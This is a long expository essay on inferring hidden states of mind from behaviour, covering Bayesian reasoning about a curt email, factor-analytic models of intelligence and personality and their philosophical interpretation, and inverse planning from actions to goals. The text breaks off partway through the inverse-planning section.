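# Inferring hidden states of mind from behaviour: the latent-variable assumption and its limits

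## The assumption that behaviour is a noisy trace of a hidden state

A hidden state, or latent variable, is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that people use to explain what they do observe. Beliefs, goals, moods, personality traits and levels of skill are all hidden states. A trace is anything observable that a hidden state may have helped to produce, such as an action, an answer on a questionnaire, a facial expression, a text or a tool. Much of psychology, and a good deal of ordinary life, consists of inferring hidden states from traces, which are treated as imperfect evidence. In *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, Bollen (2002) calls the idea that unseen causes influence visible events "at least as old as religion", and says people use it whenever they describe a worker as efficient or a student as bright. A hidden state can later become observable, as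 temperature did, on Bollen's account, when accurate thermometers came into use.

A colleague who normally writes a few friendly lines answers a long question with the single word "Fine", and the recipient concludes that the colleague is tired. That conclusion depends on a view about how tiredness affects writing, roughly that tired people write shorter and flatter emails. This view is a *forward model*, a statement of how probable each trace is, given each hidden state and the circumstances. It is called forward because it goes from cause to effect, from the state to the behaviour. Before reading the email, the recipient also has some idea of how often this colleague is tired, and statisticians call that starting probability the *prior*. The recipient combines the two to reason from the email back to the tiredness, which is called *inverse inference*.

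The assumption behind all this fits on one line:

trace = f(hidden state, circumstances) + noise

f stands for whatever process turns a state and a situation into behaviour, and the noise is everything else that affects the trace. When the trace is a number, the plus sign means ordinary addition. In the classical theory of mental tests, which Bollen reviews, an observed score equals a true score plus an error, and the true score is the average a person would get over infinitely many sittings of the same test if no sitting influenced the next. The word "Fine" is not a number, so the noise is expressed through probabilities instead, and a tired colleague writes curtly with some probability less than one.

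### What "partial" and "noisy" mean

Behaviour is only a partial trace of a hidden state because different states can produce the same behaviour. Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, repeat an example from earlier research on texting in which someone replied only "K." and the friend asked whether the sender was mad. The sender was not, but an angry sender could have typed the same reply. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call problems of this type ill-posed, meaning that the observations fit more than one answer, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what other minds are likely to contain.

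Noise poses the opposite difficulty, because one hidden state can leave different traces. The colleague may be equally tired on Monday and Tuesday but write curtly only on Monday. Some of that variation may be pure chance, but much of what is called noise has ordinary causes. Bollen writes that statisticians commonly use an equation's error term to cover inherent randomness, measurement error and all the influences the researcher left out.

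Many such influences affect emails. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users and 16 billion emails. Half of all replies had fewer than 43 words, and the most common length was five words. Replies from phones had a median of 20 words, against 60 from desktop computers. Messages received in the morning got longer replies than those received later in the day, and people wrote shorter replies on days when they received more email. So "Fine" might come from a tired colleague, or from one on a train with a phone and ninety unread messages. A recipient who sees "Sent from my iPhone" can treat the device as a known circumstance instead of as part of the noise, and that can change the inference a good deal.

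### Bayes' rule and the curt email

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for running a forward model backwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, it suits reasoning from effects to causes because people often find it fairly easy to judge how probable an effect is with the cause present and with the cause absent. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Then:

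odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the trace is under one hidden state than under another.

Suppose the colleague is tired one day in five, and an email is curt with probability 0.6 on a tired day and 0.2 on any other day. (The figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio for a curt email is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The prior odds that the colleague is tired are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds, the odds after reading a curt email, are 3 to 4. The probability that the colleague is tired is then 3/7, or about 0.43.

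Counting days gives the same answer. In a hundred days with one email each, the colleague is tired on 20 days and writes 12 curt emails on them. On the other 80 days, the colleague writes 16 curt emails. Of the 28 curt emails, 12 come from tired days, which is 3/7. A curt email more than doubles the probability that the colleague is tired, from 0.20 to 0.43, but the colleague is still more likely not to be tired.

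The 0.6 is the probability of a curt email given tiredness, but the recipient wants the probability of tiredness given a curt email. The two are easy to confuse and can differ greatly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57 per cent of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of Americans that old died that year.

The result depends on both the prior and the forward model. If only one day in twenty is a tired day, the same email, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the probability of tiredness to only 3/22, or about 0.14. Circumstances affect the result through the forward model. If the colleague wrote from a phone, and phone emails are curt with probability 0.8 on tired days and 0.7 on others, the likelihood ratio drops to 8/7. With the original prior of one in five, and assuming the colleague uses the phone equally often on both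 kinds of day, the probability of tiredness is then 2/9, or about 0.22, barely above the prior. A recipient who overlooks the phone would calculate correctly but use the wrong forward model, and get 0.43.

The likelihood ratio and the posterior probability also measure different things. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* separates three questions about a medical test result: whether it is evidence of the disease, how strongly to believe that the patient has the disease, and whether to treat the patient. The likelihood ratio shows only whether the result is evidence and how strong that evidence is. In the email case, the ratio of 3 measures how strongly "Fine" supports tiredness over its absence, and two recipients with different priors can agree on it. How strongly each should believe that the sender is tired also depends on their prior. Whether to put off an awkward request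 until tomorrow depends further on the consequences of a wrong guess.

### Why people make the assumption, and where

One hidden state can summarise many observations. "Tired" covers a colleague's short email, slow reply, yawn in the meeting and mistake in the spreadsheet. Bollen gives this as a main attraction of latent variables for scientists, who can use them to describe relations among whole classes of events instead of one idiosyncratic pair at a time. A hidden state also gives people an explanation for behaviour and helps them predict behaviour they have not seen before. Someone who thinks the colleague is tired can guess that the colleague will skip drinks that evening. Premack and Woodruff (1978), the psychologists who introduced the phrase "theory of mind", gave two reasons for calling the practice of attributing mental states a theory: nobody can observe the states directly, and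 whoever attributes them can use them to predict what others will do.

Bollen names the behaviourist B. F. Skinner as a well-known critic of latent variables in psychology. Bollen replies that even an ordinary regression equation contains an unobserved error term, so a ban on unobserved quantities would rule out nearly all of social-science statistics. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it gives much less support to any particular hidden state, because the usefulness of error terms is no reason to think that "tiredness" or "self-esteem" names a single thing inside a person. Bollen does hold scientific uses of latent variables to a stricter standard than everyday ones, saying that researchers should design studies that could show a hypothesis about a latent variable to be false.

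Fields with little else in common use the same reasoning. Psychologists infer ability from test answers, and observers infer goals from movements. Neuroscientists infer mental processes from brain scans, archaeologists infer the plans and beliefs of dead people from what they left in the ground, and readers infer an author's character or opinions from a text.

### Predicting behaviour, estimating a state, recovering a perspective

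People who reason from behaviour to mind may have any of three aims. The first is to predict what someone will do next. The second is to estimate a state that causes the behaviour, such as how tired the colleague is. The third is to recover the person's internal perspective, which is how the situation appears to them, including what they notice, believe and feel. People often achieve these aims together, so they can easily mistake success at one for success at all three.

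A model can predict behaviour very well without including any hidden state. Kooti and colleagues trained a program to sort upcoming replies into short, medium and long, three classes of nearly equal size. It was right 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for always guessing the largest class. Its 83 features included the users' ages, the hour of day and the number of emails received, but no mental state. The five most informative features all measured how long the same person's earlier replies had been. Suppose a colleague writes curtly with probability 0.9 on tired days and 0.9 on all others. Their next email is easy to predict, but the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the email carries no information about tiredness.

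Animal researchers met the same problem when they asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling to get at bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They favoured the view that Sarah attributed a purpose to the actor, but granted that this first experiment could not exclude a simpler account, in which she recognised a familiar kind of sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. The later article *Chimpanzee minds* generalises this simpler account. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can class them as a threat display and expect a charge, whether or not it also thinks of the other animal as angry.

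Estimating a state is harder to check than predicting behaviour, because the checker needs some independent access to the state. Pollmann and Roos got that access by asking recipients how positive a real message had seemed and senders how positive they had meant it to be, both on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages were close. Recipients averaged 7.25 and senders 7.39 for 171 text messages, and 7.07 and 6.92 for 61 emails. Pollmann and Roos conclude that people interpret tone correctly. For averages that seems right, and it counts against the popular belief that readers take messages to be more negative than they are. The evidence is much weaker for single messages, since the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. The spreads in the data imply that the recipient's rating of a text typically missed the sender's by about 1.7 points (root-mean-square error),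 whereas a recipient who ignored the words and always answered 7.4 would have missed by about 1.4. A good prior can therefore account for much apparent success at inferring states of mind, although the comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew the average in advance, people use rating scales differently, and most of the messages were friendly, which left few differences in tone to detect.

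Errors in estimating a state can also be systematic. Averaging over many cases reduces noise but not bias, so someone who consistently reads a sender as unhappier than they are would not correct the error by reading more of their emails. *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies with 2,866 people, in which observers tended to rate other people's emotions, especially negative ones, as more intense than those people rated them themselves. The pattern held for text, video and live conversation, and for romantic partners as well as strangers.

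Even a recipient who correctly infers that the colleague is tired may not know how the colleague sees the exchange. Perhaps the colleague thinks "Fine" was a warm and generous answer. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to believe they could communicate over email more effectively than they actually could. Two of the experiments suggest that this is because people find it hard to step outside their own perspective when they judge someone else's. The writer knows how the sentence was meant to sound, but the recipient sees only the text, and can estimate the writer's tiredness accurately without knowing the intended tone.

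### Identifiable quantities

Some questions about hidden states cannot be answered with any amount of behavioural data. A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely. Bollen writes that without identification, researchers cannot tell false parameter values from true ones "even if we have population data".

Suppose the recipient in the email example gets one email a day, keeps only a tally of how many are curt, and wants to know what share of the colleague's days are tired days. With the figures used earlier, the share of curt emails settles at 28 per cent (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). It would also settle at 28 per cent if 40 per cent of days were tired days and an email on a tired day were curt with probability 0.4, or if only 10 per cent were tired days and every email on them were curt. Ten more years of emails would let the recipient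 estimate the 28 per cent more precisely, but wouldn't help them work out which of these possibilities is true.

Now suppose the colleague keeps a sleep diary for a few months, and the recipient learns from it that the probability of a curt email really is 0.6 on tired days and 0.2 on other days. Only a 20 per cent share of tired days then fits the tally, so the share is now identifiable. Any particular day remains uncertain. Even knowing all these figures exactly, a recipient who opens one curt email and calls the colleague tired has only a 3/7 chance of being right.

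## Deciding what the hidden variable stands for

The recipient of the curt email could check a guess about tiredness against a sleep diary, but there is no such record for intelligence, extraversion or dominance. Psychologists know these variables only through the test answers they help to explain, so they have to decide what kind of thing "extraversion" is before they estimate anyone's. It could be a real property that exists whether or not anyone measures it and causes the answers. It could be a summary, such as a total score, that the researcher computes from the answers. Or it could describe a real pattern in behaviour that supports predictions, although no separate part of the person corresponds to it. A good deal of research depends on this choice. For example, looking for extraversion in the brain makes sense if it causes the answers, but may not if it is a total computed from them.

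### The one-factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated positively, and proposed that one common factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained why. Suppose every score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Spearman's model for test i is then

Xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on test i and η is the hidden factor, on the same standardised scale. The *loading* λᵢ is the correlation between the test and the factor. The remainder eᵢ covers everything else that affects test i, including measurement error. The model's main assumption is that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

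The general principle behind this is *local independence*, which means that the observed items are statistically unrelated once the hidden variable is held fixed. If the colleague in the earlier example also yawns in the meeting with probability 0.5 on the 200 tired days and 0.1 on the other 800, whether or not the email was curt, then the thousand days include 280 curt emails and 180 yawns. Both happen on 76 days, compared with about 50 if the two were unrelated. Tiredness accounts for the whole connection, because among tired days alone, or other days alone, a curt email doesn't make a yawn any more likely.

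### Reflective and formative models

In a *reflective* model, the answers depend on the hidden variable, as in Spearman's equation. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of a dominance questionnaire with items such as "I would make a good military leader". Dominant people are more inclined to agree, so differences in dominance lead to differences in the answers.

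In a *formative* model, the measurements determine the variable rather than being caused by it. For example, researchers often define socioeconomic status by income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status. Status here is a weighted combination of the measurements. It may be useful for predicting health, but the model does not require it to exist apart from them.

The direction affects which parts of the data matter. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) use the example of healthy eating in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*. One person eats vegetables because of a big garden, and another avoids sugar because of strict parents. A reflective model would put both influences into the remainders, since neither affects all the items, and would keep only what the items share. But vegetables from a garden are as healthy as any others. If healthy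 eating is just the sum of what people eat, a researcher who keeps only the shared part has measured something else, even if the model fits well.

### The argument for realism

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use the standard reflective model are committed to *realism*, the view that the hidden variable exists independently of the measurements. They argue mainly against *operationalism*, the view that a hidden variable is just the score that a particular procedure yields. An operationalist has to say that different sets of items measure different variables. If items a and b measure one variable and items b and c measure another, nobody can state the hypothesis that a, b and c all measure the same variable. Adaptive tests would also make no sense, because they give different people different questions to place everyone on one scale.

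Borsboom and colleagues also argue from the possibility of error. Suppose John's weighted score on an intelligence test is higher than Jane's. Under the theory behind the test, Jane may still be more intelligent, and the probability of such a mistake can even be calculated. But the tester can be wrong about who is more intelligent only if there is a fact about it. They extend the point to estimation in general, including Bayesian estimation, since assigning prior probabilities to possible values presupposes that one of the values is correct.

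Borsboom and colleagues argue that assuming a model is true means more than assuming it fits the data, which a critic might say is all a model need do. They point to pairs of models that fit any data equally well, although one has a single hidden variable and the other has two correlated ones. If "true" meant only "fits the answers", assuming either model would amount to assuming the other. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two hidden variables while assuming there is only one, which is a contradiction.

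These arguments are fairly convincing about what the standard model assumes, but they give no reason to believe that the assumption is correct in any particular case. Borsboom and colleagues themselves say that a model can fit well even if the variable in it does not exist.

### Empiricist replies

In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson defends a weaker commitment, building partly on the work of the philosopher Brian Hood. Hood pointed out that researchers can propose and test a hypothesis about a hidden trait while staying agnostic about whether the trait exists, but he thought they must still believe that evidence could in principle justify the hypothesis. Peterson thinks they need only believe that evidence could show a model to be *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with the observations.

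Peterson's main example is a twelve-item questionnaire, answered by 1,200 people, on whether their psychological needs are satisfied at work. One common rule for deciding which loadings count gives a three-factor model with all twelve items, while another gives a three-factor model with only six. Both fit acceptably, scoring 0.946 and 0.998 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.9 is the usual minimum. Peterson treats the models as mutually exclusive and argues that if good fit justified believing a model is true, researchers would be justified in believing a contradiction.

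That argument works only if justification is all or nothing. Someone who gives each model a probability, as in the Bayesian calculations for the email, can raise the probabilities of both models and lower those of worse ones without contradiction. But Peterson is still right on the narrower point that a researcher can use a reflective model, test it and prefer it to others without believing that its factors exist.

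Van Bork and colleagues object that this does not explain the model's peculiar features. If a factor is only a convenient summary, it is hard to see why it should discard what is unique to each item or make the items independent. Principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, does neither. They accept that a factor can serve merely as a predictor, for instance of school success, but say that researchers who want to explain why items correlate need a common cause.

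### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a middle position about beliefs and desires, developed at length in The Intentional Stance (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. People playing against a chess computer do this when they expect it to protect its queen, and they need not know anything about its circuits or program. Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. On this view, having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way and does not require a separate inner item for each belief.

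Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity may lie in the empty air under the seat, so it is not part of the chair, but there is still a fact about where it is, and a carpenter can get it wrong. The comparison weakens the argument from error. For the tester to be wrong about John, there must be some fact to be wrong about, but that fact could concern a pattern in what John does across many problems and need not involve a single inner cause.

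Dennett accepted that two attributions of belief might predict someone's behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which was right. A realist finds that hard to accept, and will also ask why the predictions succeed if no inner state matches the attributed beliefs. Dennett answers that the pattern in the behaviour is real, and that evolution or an engineer has designed the system to behave sensibly. This answer suits chess programs better than questionnaire factors, because nobody designed people to differ along the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use. Dennett's account is also about one agent's beliefs, whereas most factors describe differences among many people.

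### Differences between people and processes inside them

The standard model is fitted to data on many people, each tested once. It identifies a source of differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that this source need not operate inside any one person. Suppose some people in an office habitually write terse emails and others write chatty ones. Terseness explains why one colleague's emails are shorter than another's, but if each colleague's terseness never changes, it cannot explain why the same colleague wrote less on Tuesday than on Monday.

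A probability in the model may describe a group rather than each person in it. Suppose that people at a given level of intelligence answer a certain item correctly with probability 0.7. This could mean that each of them has a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, or that 70 per cent of them would always get it right and the other 30 per cent never would. Testing each person once gives the same data either way. To tell the difference, a tester would have to give each person the item many times and erase their memory of it between attempts.

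Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not a further step in it. Two people with equal intelligence might also fail the same test item for different reasons, one because they remember patterns poorly and the other because they have trouble imagining rotations.

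Platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person, so being taller has the same effect within a person as between people. Nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence, and Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which it fails badly. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave simulated people different internal structures, such as one factor for some and two for others. A model with one or two factors fitted the whole population very well at any given moment, even when most individuals had some other structure.

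Borsboom and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of variable, and say that psychologists do not know which kind most of their variables are:

- A *locally homogeneous* variable has the same structure within each person over time as it has between people. Mood and arousal are plausible candidates.
- A *locally heterogeneous* variable has a clear structure between people but different structures inside different people.
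- A *locally irrelevant* variable, such as a perfectly stable trait, distinguishes people from one another but does not vary within any of them.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause for at least some of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a person's position on a hidden variable is relative. If a factor follows a standard normal distribution, a score of 1 means only that 84 per cent of the population scores lower. John's score could fall from 1 to 0 because he changed or because everybody else improved, just as Vincenzo Nibali could have lost the 2014 Tour de France by riding more slowly or because a rival rode faster. A causal reading that concerns only differences between people is therefore at least consistent. Borsboom does not find it satisfying, because psychologists who study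 the neural basis of personality are plainly looking for something inside individuals.

### A hidden variable for any set of answers

Good fit alone does little to settle whether a hidden variable exists. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that for any finite set of yes/no items, some hidden variable makes the items independent if and only if the items have a joint probability distribution, that is, a consistent set of probabilities for all possible combinations of answers.

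When everybody answers every item, this condition always holds, because the proportions of people who gave each combination of answers form a joint distribution. It can fail when nobody observes all the quantities together, as happens in quantum physics. For example, no joint distribution could make each of three yes/no quantities the exact opposite of the other two, because at least two of the three must always have the same value.

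The proof constructs the hidden variable. Suppes, de Barros and Oas spell out the case of three items in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. The hidden variable has eight values, one for each pattern, and each value is as probable as its pattern. Everyone whose value is "yes-yes-no" said yes to the first two items and no to the third. Given that value, the probability of the whole pattern is 1, and so is the product of the three separate probabilities, 1 × 1 × 1. Local independence holds because answers do not vary among people with the same value.

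A variable of this kind exists for every complete set of answers, including answers that people chose by rolling dice, but it only renames the data. With twenty items it would need 2²⁰ values, just over a million. Suppes and Zanotti say that its artificial character severely limits its scientific interest.

A similar result covers correlations between events. In *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó prove that any finite set of correlations can be attributed to hidden common causes if suitable events are added to the description. They allow a different cause for each correlation, so the result does not show that a single factor could explain them all.

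### Restrictions that make a hidden variable testable

The claim that a hidden variable exists becomes testable when the researcher restricts what the variable may be like. Suppes and Zanotti proved a simple case for two items, X and Y, each scored 1 for yes and −1 for no, where "yes, no" is exactly as common as "no, yes". They also required both items to have the same expected score at each value of the hidden variable. A hidden variable that meets this requirement exists if and only if the correlation between X and Y is zero or positive.

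At each value of the hidden variable, X and Y have the same expected score, m, which may change from one value to another. Local independence makes the expected product of X and Y equal to m² at each value. Averaged over everyone, their covariance is the average of m² minus the square of the average of m. This is the variance of m, which is never negative, so a negative correlation between the items would rule out every hidden variable of this kind. Without the restriction that the items share an expected score, the eight-pattern trick, reduced to four patterns, would still provide a hidden variable.

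Spearman's model allows only one factor and requires the scores to depend on it linearly. With three tests, these restrictions exclude very little, because three correlations are just enough to solve for three loadings. In the example, the square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Many other sets of three positive correlations would also fit perfectly.

A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If its loading is 0.5, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Divide the four tests into two pairs, multiply the two correlations within the pairs, and the answer is the same for every division:

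0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168

Spearman found that school grades satisfied these *tetrad equations* quite closely, and concluded that general intelligence must exist. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Factor Analysis* (2010) call this inference a logical fallacy, because other models imply the same equations. Larger sets of tests later violated the equations, and psychologists added more factors in response.

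Good fit does not even determine what sort of variable is involved. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were answers to test items, perfectly fit a widely used one-variable model of test performance. They also cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors produces the same averages and correlations as one that sorts people into six types. The five dimensions of personality might therefore be six types of person instead.

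### Thomson's many small abilities

Spearman's most persistent critic was the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who produced the pattern of correlations Spearman expected without a general factor. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) simulated test scores with dice. The score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor. A perfect result was 1, and the results averaged 1.04 on one version of the criterion and 1.01 on a stricter one.

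Thomson admitted that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since the dice showed only that Spearman's calculations could not be used to distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones.

The later version of the model needs no careful arrangement, because each test draws on a random selection of abilities. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small abilities, all independent and equally variable. The first test uses 64% of them, the second 49% and the third 36%. A person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it uses.

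The first test then uses 6,400 abilities and the second 4,900. By chance they have about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 in common. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

The same calculation gives 0.48 for the first and third tests and 0.42 for the second and third. One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce exactly these correlations. The correlation between any two tests is the square root of the product of their shares, so the square root of each share behaves like a loading.

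The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a simulation of this model with 500 small abilities, eleven tests and fifty people. The usual test of fit did not reject a single-factor model, and over many repetitions it rejected that model about as often as it would have if the model were true. A sample much larger than fifty might reveal that the overlaps are not exactly what chance predicts, but the discrepancy shrinks as the number of small abilities grows. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a research note, examines whether the geometry of the scores might distinguish the two models where correlations cannot. The geometry would not help if all the abilities and remainders followed bell curves, because averages and correlations would then fully determine the distribution of scores.

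In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's small abilities, or "bonds", are pieces of general ability, since any of them can contribute to any test. On this view, Thomson divided *g* into parts but did not eliminate it. Tredoux also disputes Thomson's claim that the laws of chance alone produce the pattern of correlations between tests, because Thomson has to assume how large a share of the mind each test uses.

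In the example, the total of all 10,000 abilities correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and with the total held fixed, the correlations between the tests disappear. The total therefore meets every statistical requirement for Spearman's factor. But it is a sum, like socioeconomic status, and has no influence on the tests beyond that of the abilities in it. If training improved a hundred abilities that the first test uses and the third does not, the total would rise but the third score would not change. *Measuring mental capacity*, a more recent treatment of Thomson's model, calls the two accounts statistically indistinguishable but radically different as descriptions of how the brain works.

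### Abilities that strengthen one another

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes a third explanation of the correlations, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. The paper calls this *mutualism* and shows that such interactions alone can produce positive correlations during development.

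A version with only two abilities shows the mechanism. Suppose each ability would on its own grow to some limit, K₁ for one and K₂ for the other, and that these limits are equally variable and unrelated across children. Suppose also that every point of one ability adds 0.3 of a point to the other. Growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁

In the solution, x₁ is proportional to K₁ + 0.3K₂, and x₂ to K₂ + 0.3K₁. Each final ability depends on both limits, so the two abilities correlate across children at 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, even though the limits were uncorrelated and no third variable acted on both abilities.

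If intelligence develops this way, a reflective model of *g* has the causes wrong. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude that *g* would then be a formative index with no causal role, and that looking for its basis in the genes or the brain would be useless. This is consistent with the 2003 defence of realism, which Denny Borsboom also co-wrote, because that paper is about what someone assumes by choosing a reflective model, and mutualism is a reason not to choose one.

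### Many sets of scores for one factor

Even if Spearman was right and a researcher knew the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 exactly, the three test scores would not determine anyone's score on the factor. This problem, called *factor-score indeterminacy*, would remain however many people took the tests.

The best prediction of the factor from the tests is a weighted sum of the three scores. Its accuracy depends on the ratio λ²/(1 − λ²), where λ is a test's loading on the factor. The ratios for the three tests are 1.778, 0.961 and 0.563, or 3.301 in total. The tests therefore predict 3.301/4.301, or about 0.77, of the factor's variance (the squared multiple correlation). The other 0.23 comes from a part of the factor that is uncorrelated with all three tests.

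The model requires only that this unpredicted part have the right variance and be uncorrelated with the tests. If we take one set of factor scores that meets these conditions and reverse the sign of the unpredicted part for every person, the new scores have the same loadings and leave the tests just as independent, so the model fits them equally well. The two sets share the predicted part but have opposite unpredicted parts, so the correlation between them is the predicted share of the variance minus the unpredicted share, 2(0.77) − 1, or about 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, about a third of people are above average in one set and below average in the other.

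More tests reduce the problem. Twelve tests, four with each of the three loadings, would predict 93 per cent of the factor's variance, and the two most different sets of factor scores would correlate at 0.86. A realist can say that one set is correct and that we simply can't tell which from the tests. But this reply requires grounds from outside the model for thinking that the factor is a definite thing, because every admissible set fits the model equally well.

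### Evidence that could separate the readings

Interventions are the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. Van Bork and colleagues point out that if a common cause produces all the correlations between items, changing one item directly should not affect the others. If the items influence each other, the change should spread to others. For example, if children trained only in vocabulary, mutualism would predict later gains in reading, while Spearman's model would predict none. Thomson's model would predict gains on any other tests that use the same small abilities.

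Such experiments are hard to interpret because it is difficult to be sure what an intervention has changed. In an example from Van Bork and colleagues, someone who drinks a lot of alcohol will do worse on an intelligence test. The alcohol may have lowered the person's intelligence or affected the answers directly, and it is hard to tell which because the answers are the only evidence about intelligence. A defender of Spearman could likewise say that vocabulary lessons had raised *g* itself.

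Changes in the correlation as children develop can also provide evidence. In the two-ability example, if children start out with unrelated abilities, the correlation should be near zero at first and grow as the abilities interact, whereas a single cause active from the start would produce a correlation from the start. The contrast is weaker in practice, since a common cause might also take effect gradually.

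Data from one person over time can show whether a variable operates inside people. A researcher could measure the same person's mood or distress on many occasions and check whether the answers vary together as they do between people. Borsboom and colleagues report that studies of the five personality dimensions have found substantial discrepancies between the patterns within individuals and those between people. This counts against reading the dimensions as five mechanisms inside everybody, though they may still be useful for comparing people.

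Realists have answers to most of this. Van Bork and colleagues accept that data from a single sitting cannot verify a common cause, but they see this as a reason to state the causal hypothesis openly, so that other evidence can refute it. They also think researchers should do much of the work earlier, when they write the test, and should begin from a theory of how the trait produces the answers. For traits that never vary within a person, Borsboom and colleagues suggest that a realist could treat the variable as a property of the population that is absent from each individual in it. They add that such a variable would still depend on what goes on in individuals, and that researchers would have to find out which mental processes give rise to it. Some researchers have begun to do this by building models of test scores from theories of how people solve the items.

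## Working back from actions to goals and beliefs

A factor model of a questionnaire has a loading for each item, but usually no account of how the trait leads people to choose their answers. *Inverse planning* starts with an account of how goals lead to actions. An observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently, works out what someone with each possible goal would do, and compares this with what the person did. The idea is close to Dennett's intentional stance, with probabilities added. Baker and colleagues tested it in 2009 as an explanation of how people understand one another. They compare it to vision, which recovers a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics.

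### The calculation

A colleague is standing in a corridor, four steps from a coffee machine on the left and four steps from a printer on the right. An observer who wants to know where the colleague is going can proceed as follows:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability. Here the coffee machine and the printer get 0.5 each.
2. For each goal, work out the cost that would remain after each available action. If the goal is the coffee machine, a step to the left leaves 3 steps to go and a step to the right leaves 5. If the goal is the printer, the numbers are the other way round.
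3. Convert these costs into the probability of each action under each goal.
4. See what the colleague does, and update with Bayes' rule.

The conversion in step 3 needs an assumption about how reliably people choose the cheaper action. Researchers usually assume *noisy rationality*, which means that an agent usually picks better actions and picks worse ones less often the worse they are. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write the rule in terms of the cost that remains after an action:

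P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × remaining cost)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every available action, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 1, a colleague who wants coffee steps left with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88, and right with probability 0.12. A colleague who wants the printer steps left with probability 0.12. A step to the left therefore has a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4, in favour of coffee. Because the two goals started out equally likely, the probability that the colleague wants coffee rises to 0.88. A second step to the left has the same likelihood ratio, since it also leaves the colleague two steps closer to the coffee machine than a step to the right would. The two steps together have a ratio of e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability to 0.98.

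The number β (beta) determines how strongly cost affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the action with the lowest cost. At β = 1, an action that leaves one more step to go than the alternative is 37 per cent as likely to be chosen.

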